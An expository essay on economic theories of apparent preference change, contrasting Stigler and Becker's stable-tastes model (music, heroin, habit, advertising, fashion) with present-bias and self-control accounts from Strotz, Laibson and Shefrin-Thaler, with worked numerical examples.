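# Fixed tastes or divided selves: Stigler and Becker versus Thaler and Shefrin on apparent preference change

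## What does it mean for a preference to change?

Apparent preference change is a change in what a person chooses that looks like a change in what they want. For example, someone who never cared for music starts going to concerts twice a week, or someone who resolved on Sunday to save spends the money on Friday. Economists have offered two different explanations. The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), argued that basic tastes stay fixed and that choices change because costs and circumstances do. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1981, modelled a person who breaks plans as if they had two conflicting sets of preferences, one far-sighted and one short-sighted. Much of the disagreement depends on what a preference is, so it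 helps to define the term before comparing the two explanations.

### Choices, preferences and tastes

A preference is a comparison in which an agent ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that the comparison is subjective, so "Anna prefers tea to coffee" describes Anna, not the merits of tea. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. Economists once thought of those numbers as amounts of pleasure and derived preferences from them. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, and economists came to treat the ranking as basic and the numbers as a way of writing it down. Any numbers in the right order can represent a simple ranking, but when utilities are added across days, as the models below require, the sizes of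 the gaps between the numbers matter too.

A person's ranking of goods can change even if her basic preferences don't. In October she may want a load of wood more than a crate of bricks because she means to heat the house. In May she may want the bricks more because she means to build a shed. Yet her ranking of warmth against sheds may not have changed. "Tastes" here means the basic preferences that remain after an economist has accounted for prices, income, knowledge and skill. A shopper who switches from butter to margarine when butter doubles in price has not changed her tastes.

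Nobody observes a taste directly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. If a person picks X when Y was available, then X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. Economists call this approach revealed preference. It is simple, but it has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl when the alternative is nothing, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Going by her choices alone, she ranks having no fruit above having an apple in the first case and below it in the second. She declines the last apple out of politeness, and taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. Beliefs cause a similar problem, since a student's choice of degree depends on what she thinks it will lead to as well as on what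 she wants from life.

An economist who claims that tastes have changed, or that they have not, is inferring this from purchases, hours and bank balances at two dates. The economist decides what else differed between the dates and attributes the remaining change to taste. If the economist overlooks a change in a price, a skill or a belief, its effect will look like a new taste. A change in people's choices is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that their tastes have changed.

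### Drift and reversal

Two patterns of changing choice need separating, because they pose different puzzles.

The first is drift, which is slow and mostly goes in one direction. A listener spends three hours a week on music this year, four next year and five the year after. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist whom Stigler and Becker quote, thought that listening to good music tends to strengthen a person's taste for it. Drift need not break any plan. The listener never resolved to stay at three hours, and she probably doesn't regret reaching five.

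In a reversal, a person makes a plan and then does something else when the moment comes, although nothing unexpected has happened. In the standard case, from Laibson's 1997 article on saving, *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, this year I want to start an aggressive savings plan next year, but when next year arrives I want to put off the sacrifice for another year. If the saver's boiler explodes and she spends the money on a new one, she is responding to news rather than reversing, and a perfectly steady person would do the same.

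Reversal is odd because the old ranking comes back. The saver who spends in January still wants to save from February. She favours saving in any month that is far enough off, but favours spending today. By contrast, a listener who has drifted from three hours to five does not revert to three when asked about next year. This suggests that the saver's ranking depends on how far away the options are, so explaining it involves discounting.

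### Steady discounting and present bias

People usually want good things sooner. The standard way to model this is exponential discounting, in which each further day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor δ (delta), a number above zero and no greater than 1. A stream of daily utilities u₀, u₁, u₂ is then worth

u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

to the person who looks at it from day 0.

Suppose a person can have 10 units of enjoyment on day 1 or 15 on day 2. The units are enjoyment rather than money because a person who can borrow or save need not enjoy money on the day it arrives. With δ = 0.9, the options are worth 9 and 12.15 on day 0, so she plans to wait. On day 1 they are worth 10 and 13.5, so she does wait. If she is far more impatient, with δ = 0.6, the values are 6 and 5.4 on day 0, then 10 and 9 on day 1, so she plans to take the 10 and does. However impatient she is, she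 never changes her mind, because moving a day closer multiplies both values by the same factor.

Reversal requires a different set of weights. Laibson uses 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, which he credits to a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak on how generations care for one another. Everything in the future is discounted once by β (beta), and again by δ (delta) for each period of delay. Laibson calls this quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it imitates the hyperbola-shaped curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people, which are steep over short delays and flat over long ones. If β is 0.6 and, for simple arithmetic, δ is 1, the weights are 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and so on.

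| Discounting | Seen from day 0: 10 on day 1, or 15 on day 2 | Seen from day 1 | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, δ = 0.9 | 9 or 12.15 | 10 or 13.5 | Plans to wait, and waits |
| Steady, δ = 0.6 | 6 or 5.4 | 10 or 9 | Plans to take the 10, and takes it |
| Present-biased, β = 0.6, δ = 1 | 6 or 9 | 10 or 9 | Plans to wait, then takes the 10 |

From day 0 both rewards lie in the future, both take the markdown, and 9 beats 6. On day 1 the 10 has become immediate and escapes the markdown while the 15 still bears it, so 10 beats 9. No information arrived overnight and neither reward changed. With these numbers the person reverses whenever β is below two thirds, since that is the point at which 15β drops under 10. At β = 0.7 she would hold out for the 15. (Laibson uses 0.6 to draw an illustrative curve, and nothing here depends on its being a good estimate for real people.)

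The extra weight on the immediate is called present bias, and the switch it produces is called time inconsistency, which means wanting to depart from one's own earlier plan although nothing unexpected has happened. The term "present-biased preferences" comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 article *Doing It Now or Later*, which applies the same formula to unpleasant tasks. In their example, people are asked in February to choose between seven hours of a nasty job on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Appealing to the reader's own experience rather than to an experiment, they suggest that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most would put the job off. The formula gives that result with β = 0.6. In February the costs are 4.2 for April 1 and 4.8 for April 15, but on April 1 they are 7 and 4.8.

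### Strotz's problem

The economist who first worked this out was Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a person with a fixed stock of consumption to spread over a stretch of time, with no risk and no surprises. At date τ the person values a whole path of consumption C(t) at

∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

where u is the utility of consuming at date t and λ is the weight that the person gives to a date according to its distance from now. The best plan equalises the weighted marginal utility λ · u′ across all dates. If it did not, the person could do better by moving a little consumption from one date to another.

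Strotz then asked whether the person would stick to the plan if free to reconsider it later. By then τ has advanced, and the weighting function has shifted forward with it. The old plan is still the best one only if this shift multiplies the weight of every remaining date by the same factor, which leaves comparisons between dates unchanged. The functions with this property are λ(t) = kᵗ, which is exponential discounting. In Strotz's example, exponential weights give 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1957 as in 1956, so a person would divide consumption between them the same way in either year. The present-biased weights 1, 0.6, 0.6 lack this property, because day 2 counts as much as day 1 when viewed from day 0 but only 0.6 as much when viewed from day 1.

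It matters that λ depends on how far away a date is, not on the date itself. Strotz might care especially about drinking champagne on September 26 because that is his birthday, and he would care just as much in March as in August. A preference of that kind belongs in u and never upsets a plan. Plans are upset when September 26 gains weight relative to other dates merely because it is getting close.

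A person with the wrong sort of λ who keeps reconsidering will follow only the first part of each successive plan. If the weights favour the near future, every plan schedules austerity to start soon. Strotz calls a person who never notices this a spendthrift, and he names two ways that someone who does notice can respond. One is precommitment, removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. His epigraph is the passage in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. His everyday examples include Christmas clubs, savings schemes that lock money away until December at poor rates of return, and his own decision to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

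The worked example shows why such a person would pay to commit herself. On day 0 she knows that, left alone, she will take the 10, which is worth 6 to her now. Locking herself into the day 2 reward is worth 9 to her now, so she would give up as much as 5 of the 15 to do it. On day 1 she will want to be let out, and the lock will prevent that. A steady discounter would pay nothing for the lock, because she will carry out her plan anyway.

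When no lock is available, the other response is what Strotz calls consistent planning: choosing the best plan among those you will actually carry out. This can have perverse results. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who do not foresee their own change of mind, from sophisticated people, who do. Suppose our present-biased person could also take 7 on day 0 and forgo the later rewards. If she is naive, she compares 7 now with the 15 she expects to wait for, which is worth 9 to her today, so she holds off, and on day 1 she takes the 10. If she is sophisticated, she knows that holding off will get her only the 10, which is worth 6 today, so she takes the 7 and ends up with less than if she were naive. Only sophisticated people look for locks, so the absence of precommitment is poor evidence that a person has no self-control problem. Strotz had another reason to expect people to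 bind themselves less than his theory might suggest. They are unsure what they will want and what will turn up, and will give something up to keep their options open.

This person ranks the two dated rewards differently on day 1 than on day 0, even though she applies the same rule on both days, marking down everything but the present. Strotz denied that her tastes had changed in any unexpected way, but called her "a different person with a new discount function". It is reasonable to say either that her preference changed or that it didn't, as long as the description specifies whether "preference" means the ranking or the rule.

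Shefrin and Thaler thought Strotz had implicitly sided with the earlier preference without putting a reason into his model. A man might prefer fish for dinner when he shops at three in the afternoon, but know that he will prefer meat by dinner time. The change alone gives him no reason to favour his afternoon preference and buy fish. Another man always orders too much when he is hungry and surrounded by kitchen smells, but would order sensibly by telephone at three. He has a reason to bind himself to the earlier order, because he regards the hungry one as a mistake. Shefrin and Thaler wanted to represent a conflict that a person feels at a single moment, not just a series of successive preferences.

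### Fixed tastes, divided selves, or new tastes

Stigler and Becker hold that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that an economist faced with a change in behaviour should keep looking for a changed price or income. In their music example, past listening has built up the listener's skill, which they call consumption capital. Appreciation now takes her less time, which they treat as a fall in its price, while her taste for it is unchanged. This explains drift, but they have much less to offer on reversal. They maintain that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply no discounting for time, and say they know of no significant behaviour that time preference has illuminated. A person who doesn't discount waits for the 15 on both days, so a broken plan would have to come from some cost or circumstance that the example leaves out. Shefrin and Thaler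 start from the broken plan and explain it by a far-sighted planner managing a series of doers, each interested only in the present. A third possibility, which Marshall took for granted, is that tastes simply change and the listener now loves music more than she did. Her rising hours fit that explanation as well as they fit Stigler and Becker's.

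## How can fixed tastes produce changing choices?

Stigler and Becker argue that a music lover spends more time listening to music because she becomes better at appreciating it, and they explain heroin use, habit, advertising and fashion in similar ways.

Stigler and Becker think tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they are there, will be there next year, and are the same for everyone. That is how they read the proverb in their title, "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (there is no disputing about tastes). People usually take it as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be about taste. On that reading, you can tell a man that he is satisfying his desires inefficiently, but you have to take the desires as they are.

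Stigler and Becker claim that tastes are stable over a person's life and similar from one person to another. Their music example depends only on stability. Their comparisons of young people with old people, and of the United States with India, also depend on similarity.

Stigler and Becker don't claim to prove that tastes are fixed. The claim is an assertion about the world rather than a proposition in logic, and they list several things it cannot yet explain, including inflation and the fact that blood banks bear no responsibility for the quality of their blood. They defend it as a guide to research. An economist who attributes a difference in behaviour to a difference in taste must stop and pass the problem to a psychologist or an anthropologist. One who rules out that answer must keep looking, "often long and frustratingly", for a difference in prices or incomes, and will sometimes find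 one. Stigler and Becker ask readers to adopt whichever assumption yields more useful results.

This is a weaker claim than the claim that tastes are as fixed as mountains. A mechanic who refuses on principle to blame the driver will find more faults in cars, even though some drivers are at fault. If economists who look for hidden prices keep finding them, that is a good reason to look for them first, but only modest evidence that tastes never change.

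A year earlier, Becker (1976) had said more bluntly in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* that economists assumed preferences did not change much because they had contributed little to understanding how preferences form. He thought the assumption also protected economists from the temptation to rescue a failed prediction by postulating whatever shift in preferences would explain it. Becker put stable preferences at the heart of economics, alongside maximising behaviour and market equilibrium, but Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, reports that he later stopped regarding them as a foundation.

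Explaining a change in choices by a change in price implies specific predictions. Explaining it by a change in taste does not, because a taste can shift in any direction and by any amount. If music has become cheaper for someone, she should consume more of it, and she should also consume more when anything else makes it cheaper.

### What a household produces

Many people change how they rank market goods, so the fixed tastes must be for something else. Becker names health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy. He thinks of oranges, cars and medical care as inputs that a household combines with its own time and skill to produce the things it cares about. Here, "commodities" means these household products, not raw materials such as wheat or copper.

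Stigler and Becker write the household's problem as maximising

U(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Y).

Zᵢ is the amount of commodity i, Xᵢ the market goods used to produce it, tᵢ the time, S the household's skills and other human capital, and Y all other inputs. The utility function U stays the same, but a household can get more or less of a commodity from the same goods and time when its skill or knowledge changes.

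Nobody sells commodities, so they have no market price. Their shadow price is what it costs the household to make one more unit. Suppose a woman cooks dinner at home, using £4 of ingredients and an hour in which she could have earned £12. The dinner costs her £16. If her wage rises to £20 an hour, it costs her £24. If her wage stays at £12 and she learns to cook the same dinner in half an hour, it costs her £10. An economist who looked only at supermarket prices would miss both changes, because those prices stayed the same.

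Stigler and Becker also redefine income as full income, the most money a household could earn with its time and other resources, and they measure it against shadow prices rather than shop prices.

A household does best when the ratio of any two commodities' marginal utilities equals the ratio of their shadow prices. If one commodity's shadow price is twice another's, one more unit of it should bring twice as much extra utility. Otherwise, the household could gain by shifting some time or money between them. In Becker's simple version, time is the only scarce resource, so a commodity's shadow price is the time it takes to produce one more unit. People then consume less of a commodity when it starts to take longer to produce.

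Pollak, who uses the household production model and has spent much of his career criticising Becker's versions of it, thinks this account separates prices from tastes too neatly. Suppose a man likes cooking. An hour of cooking gives him both a dinner and enjoyment, which Pollak calls joint production. The dinner's shadow price then depends partly on how much he likes to cook, so two people with the same kitchen and the same skill can face different shadow prices because their tastes differ. An economist who explained their different dinners by their different shadow prices would unknowingly be explaining them by tastes.

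Pollak thinks joint production is pervasive, because most people care how they spend their time. Music seems an especially difficult case, since many listeners enjoy the hour itself and would not describe it as time given up for something else. The argument about music applies without complication only to a listener who values her listening time for the appreciation it produces.

### Music

In *Principles of Economics*, Marshall stated a law that each addition to a person's stock of a thing brings less extra benefit than the one before. Music seems to be a counterexample, because people who hear a lot of good music often want to hear more. Marshall answered that his law describes a man at one time. Over a longer period the man's character may change, and "the man is not the same at the beginning as at the end". Marshall gave the same answer for avarice, ambition, cleanliness and drunkenness.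 Stigler and Becker quote him only as far as the music, and try to explain the rising demand without assuming that the man's tastes change.

They start from a utility function with two commodities, U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. Appreciation depends on listening time t and on music capital S, which is one kind of consumption capital. More of either produces more appreciation, and a listener with more capital gets more out of each extra hour. Capital in turn depends on the past:

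Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ).

Her capital in year j depends on how much music she appreciated in earlier years and on her education, E. Stigler and Becker call the addiction beneficial if past appreciation raises present capital and harmful if it lowers it. They use both words only in this sense, so a harmful addiction need not hurt anyone else, and they don't assume the addict is unwise.

As her music capital grows, the shadow price of music appreciation falls relative to the price of other things, and she consumes more of it. Stigler and Becker note that this can also be described as a rise in the marginal utility of an hour's listening. The hour is worth more to her because she can do more with it, while her utility function U stays the same. They suggest that education helps people build music capital, which would explain why educated people consume more "good" music, by which they mean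 the music that educated people like.

An example with numbers shows how much listening time changes. Suppose she has ten free hours to divide between music and other things. She produces M = S·t units of appreciation in t hours, and Z = 10 − t units of everything else in the hours that remain. Her utility function treats the two commodities symmetrically and has a constant elasticity of substitution s, which measures how readily she replaces one commodity with the other when their relative price changes. A unit of appreciation takes her 1/S hours and a unit of Z takes her one hour, so she does best where M/Z = Sˢ. Putting in M = S·t and Z = 10 − t gives

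t/(10 − t) = Sˢ⁻¹.

At first S is 1 and she listens for five hours. Years of concerts then double S to 2. If s is 2, the ratio of music hours to other hours rises from 1 to 2, so she listens for 6.67 hours and gets 13.33 units of appreciation, up from 5. Someone watching her would think she had grown to love music more, but her utility function has not changed.

If s is 0.5, she still consumes more appreciation, 8.28 units, but her skill lets her get it in only 4.14 hours, which leaves more time for other things. So listening time rises with skill only when demand for appreciation is elastic, which in this example means s is above 1. Stigler and Becker expected this to surprise readers, because people tend to associate addiction with demand that hardly responds to price.

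The example leaves something out. The listener takes S as given and ignores what this year's listening will do for her in later years. In the full model she takes account of it, and the shadow price of appreciation in year j is

w/MPⱼ − Aⱼ.

Here w is the value of an hour of her time and MPⱼ is the appreciation that one more hour would produce, so w/MPⱼ is the cost of the time needed for another unit. Appreciating more music this year gives her more capital in every later year, so she needs less time to reach the same level of appreciation. Aⱼ, the return on this investment, is the value of all that saved time, discounted at the interest rate.

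Suppose her time is worth £12 an hour and a unit of appreciation takes her an hour. Another unit this year would save her five minutes, worth £1, in each of her remaining years. With five years left and no interest, A is £5 and the shadow price is £12 − £5 = £7. When she has only one year left, A is £1. If skill has by then cut the time per unit to half an hour, the shadow price has fallen to £6 − £1 = £5. If skill has cut the time only to 45 minutes, the price has risen to £9 − £1 = £8.

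So practice lowers the price of music, while having fewer years left raises it. Stigler and Becker argue that practice has the larger effect while a person is young, because losing one year out of fifty makes little difference to A. They concede that the price might not keep falling at other ages, but assume for the time being that it does. The lifelong fall is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one for the early years.

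The investment return also affects when people listen. A young listener gets little from each hour but has many years in which to use what she learns, so she spends more time listening than her present skill alone would justify. Her hours may stay level or fall as she ages, even while her appreciation keeps rising. Late in life she has less incentive to build capital, and a large stock takes more effort to maintain. If her capital runs down, the price of appreciation rises again, and with elastic demand she will spend less time on music. Stigler and Becker conclude that addiction to music may be stronger in youth than in old age, which does not follow from Marshall's growing taste alone.

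### Heroin

Stigler and Becker use the same equations for heroin as for music, but reverse a sign. The commodity is euphoria, and past euphoria reduces the capital that helps to produce more of it. A user who has built up a tolerance gets less euphoria from the same dose. The investment return becomes an extra cost, so the shadow price is w/MPⱼ + Aⱼ. With the figures from the music example, a unit of euphoria that costs £12 today and adds £1 to costs in each of five later years has a shadow price of £17. Someone who foresees these later costs will use less heroin when young, and may never start.

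If he does start, his capital falls, the price of euphoria rises, and he consumes less euphoria over time, though he may still take more heroin. In the earlier ten-hour example, each dose takes an hour's work to buy. At first S is 1, and he works 5 hours for 5 units of euphoria. Tolerance then halves S, so a unit of euphoria takes two doses. If s is 0.5, he raises his input from 5 hours to 5.86 and his euphoria falls from 5 units to 2.93, even though his utility function hasn't changed.

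Whether his use grows depends on the elasticity, as the four combinations show.

| Change in consumption capital | Elasticity of substitution s | Hours spent (5 before) | Amount enjoyed (5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S doubles to 2 | 2 | 6.67 | 13.33 |
| S doubles to 2 | 0.5 | 4.14 | 8.28 |
| S halves to 0.5 | 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| S halves to 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.86 | 2.93 |

Stigler and Becker argue that inelastic demand causes addiction, by which they mean use that grows with exposure. Most people would say the reverse, that heroin hooks its users and that, once hooked, they will pay almost any price. In the two bottom rows of the table, the body's tolerance develops in the same way, but the user cuts back from 5 hours to 3.33 when s is 2 and increases his use when s is 0.5. The elasticity was there before he took anything, so the growth in use results from it.

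This follows from the model, but partly because of what the model leaves out. The elasticity belongs to the utility function, which Stigler and Becker assume never changes, so they exclude the possibility that months of heroin alter how badly a person needs the next dose. They also assume that tastes are similar between people, so the two bottom rows have to describe two different commodities, not two people with different tastes for euphoria. This is a problem because if one heroin user stops while another escalates, the reason has to lie in their incomes, the prices they face or the capital they have, and Stigler and Becker don't say what it is. They write that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

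Stigler and Becker do draw a testable conclusion about policy. Suppose a tax doubles the price of a dose from one hour's work to two, while S stays at 1. With s at 0.5, the user cuts his doses from 5 to 2.93 but works 5.86 hours to pay for them, up from 5. With s at 2, he cuts his doses from 5 to 1.67 and works only 3.33 hours. Use therefore grows with tolerance among the people whose doses a tax reduces least and whose spending it increases. Stigler and Becker infer that excise taxes and the imprisonment of dealers mainly take resources away from addicts when an addiction is harmful, and mainly reduce consumption when it is beneficial. They also suggest using elasticity to tell which kind of addiction someone has when use of a good grows with exposure. Low elasticity points to a harmful addiction and high elasticity to a beneficial one.

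Stigler and Becker add that a user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off with heroin than he would be if somebody stopped him, and better off still if a technology such as methadone could weaken the later effects. This conclusion applies only to a person who accurately weighed the whole course of his addiction in advance, a case that Becker and Kevin Murphy worked out in full in 1988. It leaves open how many addicts did so.

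### Habit, advertising and fashion

Habit poses a different problem because behaviour stays the same when prices and incomes change. John Stuart Mill thought that sentiment and inherited maxims governed rulers' conduct even against their own interests. Stigler and Becker reply that gathering information for a decision and working out what it implies takes effort, so people are often better off repeating what worked last time.

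They illustrate this with a shopper who buys one unit of something in each period. Searching for the best price costs C. After a search she pays p, and the price at her chosen shop then creeps up by a fraction g with each purchase. To keep her total cost lowest, she should make about

r = √(2C/(g·p))

purchases between one search and the next. If the item costs £10, a search costs £5 and the price creeps up by 1 per cent each time, r is 10. She goes back to the same shop ten times in a row and spends about £11 per purchase, including her share of the search. Searching every time would cost her £15. If a search cost £20, she would go back twenty times. She looks like a loyal customer, but she would behave the same way if she felt no loyalty at all.

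The same reasoning applies to ways of life as well as shops. People build up knowledge and skills that suit their surroundings, and it is rarely worth replacing them for a change that will soon pass. Stigler and Becker expect young people to respond more than old people to a permanent change, because the young have less invested in the old ways and more years to benefit from learning new ones. The usual explanation is that the young are more easily attracted by novelty. Both explanations fit the gap between young and old after a permanent change, but they differ on a change that everyone expects to be brief. People who simply liked novelty would still take it up, whereas Stigler and Becker's explanation implies that people would mostly ignore it.

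Advertising seems a harder case for fixed tastes. John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that the central function of modern advertising is to create desires. Stigler and Becker argue that advertising changes what people know, or think they know, about what a product will do for them. In their model, a household gets Z = g(A)·x units of a commodity from x units of the product, where g rises with advertising A and also depends on the household's education and other influences. If the product's price is pₓ, the commodity's shadow price is pₓ/g.

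A bottle of scent that costs £30 and brings one unit of prestige gives prestige a shadow price of £30. If advertising persuades a buyer that the bottle brings 1.5 units, the shadow price falls to £20 and she buys more. Alternatively, the firm can raise the price of the bottle to £45, and she still pays £30 for a unit of prestige. The argument holds whether or not the advertisement is true, and Stigler and Becker say that the household believes it "correctly or incorrectly". Someone who shares Galbraith's worry could accept this argument and still object that the firm had fooled its customer.

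From this they derive a result about competition. Textbook firms in perfectly competitive markets have no reason to advertise, because their customers already know everything. Stigler and Becker's firms compete in the market for commodities. A jeweller may be the only maker of a certain brooch and still compete with expensive furs, large cars and elaborate parties, all of which supply prestige. The extra revenue from another unit of advertising is

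π·g′·X·(1 − 1/ε),

where π is the price of the commodity, g′ is the extra amount of it that more advertising adds to each unit of product, X is the firm's output, and ε is the elasticity of demand for the firm's commodity, taken as a positive number. If π·g′·X is £100, the return is £50 when ε is 2, £80 when ε is 5, and the full £100 when competition is perfect. A firm in a less competitive market gains less because the extra prestige it supplies drives down the price of prestige.

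So firms should advertise more where competition for the commodity is stiffer. Stigler and Becker note in a footnote that this result may fail if firms in more competitive markets also find it harder to set their products apart. That seems likely to matter in practice, since a product with many close rivals is often hard to distinguish from them. Becker later took a different approach. *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) treats advertisements as complements to the goods they promote, so that both enter a stable "metautility" function.

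People who follow fashion abandon what they recently admired, which looks fickle. Stigler and Becker suggest that the commodity they want is social distinction, and that their taste for it stays fixed while the clothes that provide it change. They write person i's distinction as Rᵢ = Dᵢ + hᵢ, where Dᵢ comes from his social surroundings and hᵢ from his own efforts, such as dressing well, giving to approved charities or choosing a prestigious job.

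Suppose a man gets 6 units of distinction from his surroundings (D) and 4 from his own efforts (h), and a rise in his income makes him want 10 per cent more than his total of 10. If his surroundings don't change, he has to supply the extra unit himself, which raises his efforts from 4 to 5, or by 25 per cent. An ordinary demand for distinction thus produces a strong demand for fashionable things, which fits the common belief that fashion is a luxury. If everyone else also gets richer and dresses better, D might drop to 5, and he would then need 6 units of effort to reach the same 11. People who feel forced to follow a fashion are replacing distinction they lost because of what others did. Stigler and Becker therefore expect people in rich countries such as the United States to give more attention to fashion than people in poor ones such as India, even if their tastes are the same.

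Stigler and Becker also expect fashion to concentrate on things that other people can see and that wear out fairly soon. For example, fashion affects furniture more than houses, and it doesn't affect pistons. These predictions about where fashion occurs and who pursues it are sensible, but they don't explain why one style succeeds and another fails. Stigler and Becker say only that a stylish person has to predict which novelties others will approve of, and that training helps. They call their remarks on fashion tentative.

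### Time preference

Stigler and Becker answer economists who explain behaviour by impatience much more briefly. They quote Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, an Austrian economist who held that people systematically undervalue their future wants. They complain that, on his theory, the taste for consumption in 1984 keeps rising as 1984 approaches, so it is not stable. Their own music model applies a discount rate to future utility, but they retract this in a footnote, arguing that stable preferences imply a rate of zero. The model still includes an interest rate, because even a perfectly patient person would rather have £100 now than later if she can lend it out.

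In the footnote, Stigler and Becker reject more than stable tastes require. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate gives 1984 more weight as it approaches, but she still keeps to her plans. Her tastes are unstable only if a taste means the weight she gives to a date as seen from today. Present bias does lead people to break their plans, so there is a stronger case for calling their tastes unstable. By ruling out all discounting, Stigler and Becker treat the two cases alike.

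Stigler and Becker also say in a footnote that time preference gets in the way of explaining how people allocate resources over their lives and why real incomes grow, and that they would argue the point "given additional space". They may have lacked space because of a letter that the editor of the *American Economic Review* sent them on April 26, 1976, which Freedman (2016) prints in *In Search of the Two-Handed Economist*. The editor and the referee liked the paper but found its claims unfulfilled and its tone self-congratulatory. The editor also thought it was too long. He found the section on advertising the most interesting and original, but wrote that the material on time preference and search theory had wandered too far from behaviour that people had explained by changing tastes. The published article gives time preference one paragraph and that footnote, so Stigler and Becker probably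 cut the material in response.

The editor's more serious complaint was that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to yield any hypothesis that evidence could refute. Bianchi (2020), in *George Stigler*, makes a similar criticism of the published paper, which she thinks demonstrates the theory's flexibility more than any richer understanding of choice. The editor's complaint seems too strong for addiction, at least in the published version. If people's use of a drug grew with exposure and fell sharply whenever its price rose, that would count against Stigler and Becker's account of harmful addiction. Their claim that euphoria declines as doses increase is harder to test. Pollak points out that an economist can measure the time someone spends listening to music, but that "music appreciation" looks more like a utility number than the output of a production process, and the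 same is true of euphoria.

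## Could any evidence show that tastes really change?

No change in a person's choices can refute the bare claim that tastes are fixed, because an economist can always attribute the old and new choices to a single utility function that takes the person's history into account. Evidence matters only when the economist makes a more specific claim, such as that everyone has the same tastes or that past consumption affects choices only by changing shadow prices.

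### One function for every history

Suppose a woman drinks tea at twenty and coffee at forty, although the two have always cost the same. Write u(x; h) for the utility she gets from drink x given her history h. At twenty, u gives tea 2 and coffee 1. At forty, it gives tea 1 and coffee 2. It looks as though her taste has changed. But now define

U(x, h) = u(x; h)

and treat her history as one of the things U describes. U gives 2 to tea at twenty, 1 to coffee at twenty, 1 to tea at forty and 2 to coffee at forty. Those numbers are the same whatever her age. Her history has changed but U has not, and she always picks the drink to which U gives the higher number.

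The same trick works for any sequence of choices. Each choice adds to a person's history, so she never chooses twice with exactly the same history, and no later choice can contradict an earlier one.

Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of economic models of unstable preferences, concludes that the stability of preferences is strictly speaking a matter of definition. When behaviour changes, an economist can say that the utility function changed, or can find something else that changed at the same time and add it to the function. An economist who finds nothing can still suppose that something unobservable changed, and Jacobs gives Stigler and Becker's human capital as the prime example. Some of these additions are harmless. For example, adding the season to the function explains why a person wants ice cream in July and winter boots in January without a change in tastes.

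Relabelling can also turn Stigler and Becker's music lover into someone whose taste has changed. Let p be the price of an hour of music, measured in units of other things. If her skill is S and her elasticity of substitution is s, the ratio of her music hours to her other consumption is Sˢ⁻¹/pˢ. If instead her skill stays at 1 but she puts a growing weight a on music in her utility function, the ratio becomes aˢ/pˢ. When s is 2, either doubling S or raising a from 1 to about 1.41 doubles the ratio at every price. An economist who knows only her hours and the prices she pays cannot tell whether she has become better at listening or fonder of music.

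If an economist assumes that a shopper's history does not affect her choices, purchases can refute the claim that her tastes are fixed. If she buys basket A when she could have afforded B, and later buys B when she could have afforded A, no single strict ranking of baskets fits both purchases. Jacobs reports that studies of consumption over time have rarely found such contradictions. This is weaker evidence for fixed tastes than it seems, because incomes rose through most of the data, and buying a basket this year does not contradict last year's choice if the shopper could not have afforded that basket then. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem and have found many contradictions. However, Stigler and Becker never claimed that people have a fixed ranking of market goods.

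### What the fixed-taste account rules out

Stigler and Becker call their hypothesis "trivial" because it is merely a proposal to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. Its testable content comes from three restrictions they add to the idea of a fixed utility function.

One of Stigler and Becker's claims is that people have similar tastes. If so, two people with the same prices, income and capital would not make systematically different choices. Stigler and Becker claim that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes", and call such assumptions a crutch for an analysis that has bogged down. They mention Reuben Kessel's explanation of why so few Jews farmed. Persecution had repeatedly forced Jews to flee, so they invested in skills they could take with them instead of in land. This is a good explanation that doesn't require a special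 distaste for farming. Stigler and Becker admit that someone could still ask why these people were Jews and not Christians or Muslims.

This restriction is very hard to test, because nobody can measure all of a person's capital. If two sisters from the same home grow up to like different music, an economist can always suppose that one of them had a better teacher.

Stigler and Becker also allow experience, advertising and other influences to affect choices only through shadow prices and full income. This restricts how households can respond in ways that a change in taste would not. For example, if a commodity becomes more expensive and a household receives just enough extra income to afford what it consumed before, the household cannot respond by consuming more of that commodity.

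Stigler and Becker acknowledge that if behaviour stays the same while prices and incomes change, this "might contradict" their approach. Search costs can explain why a household ignores a small or temporary change, but Stigler and Becker would find it much harder to explain why a household ignored a large and lasting price change it knew about.

The price restriction also allows a test of the music model. Suppose an economist estimates from changes in ticket prices that a listener's s is 0.5, and finds from separate tests of how well she picks out themes and instruments that her skill has doubled. Her ratio of music hours to other things should then fall to about 0.71 of what it was. If it rises instead, the model is wrong about her. The separate measurement of skill is essential because, without it, Stigler and Becker could say that her capital must have fallen and that music was a harmful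 addiction for her all along.

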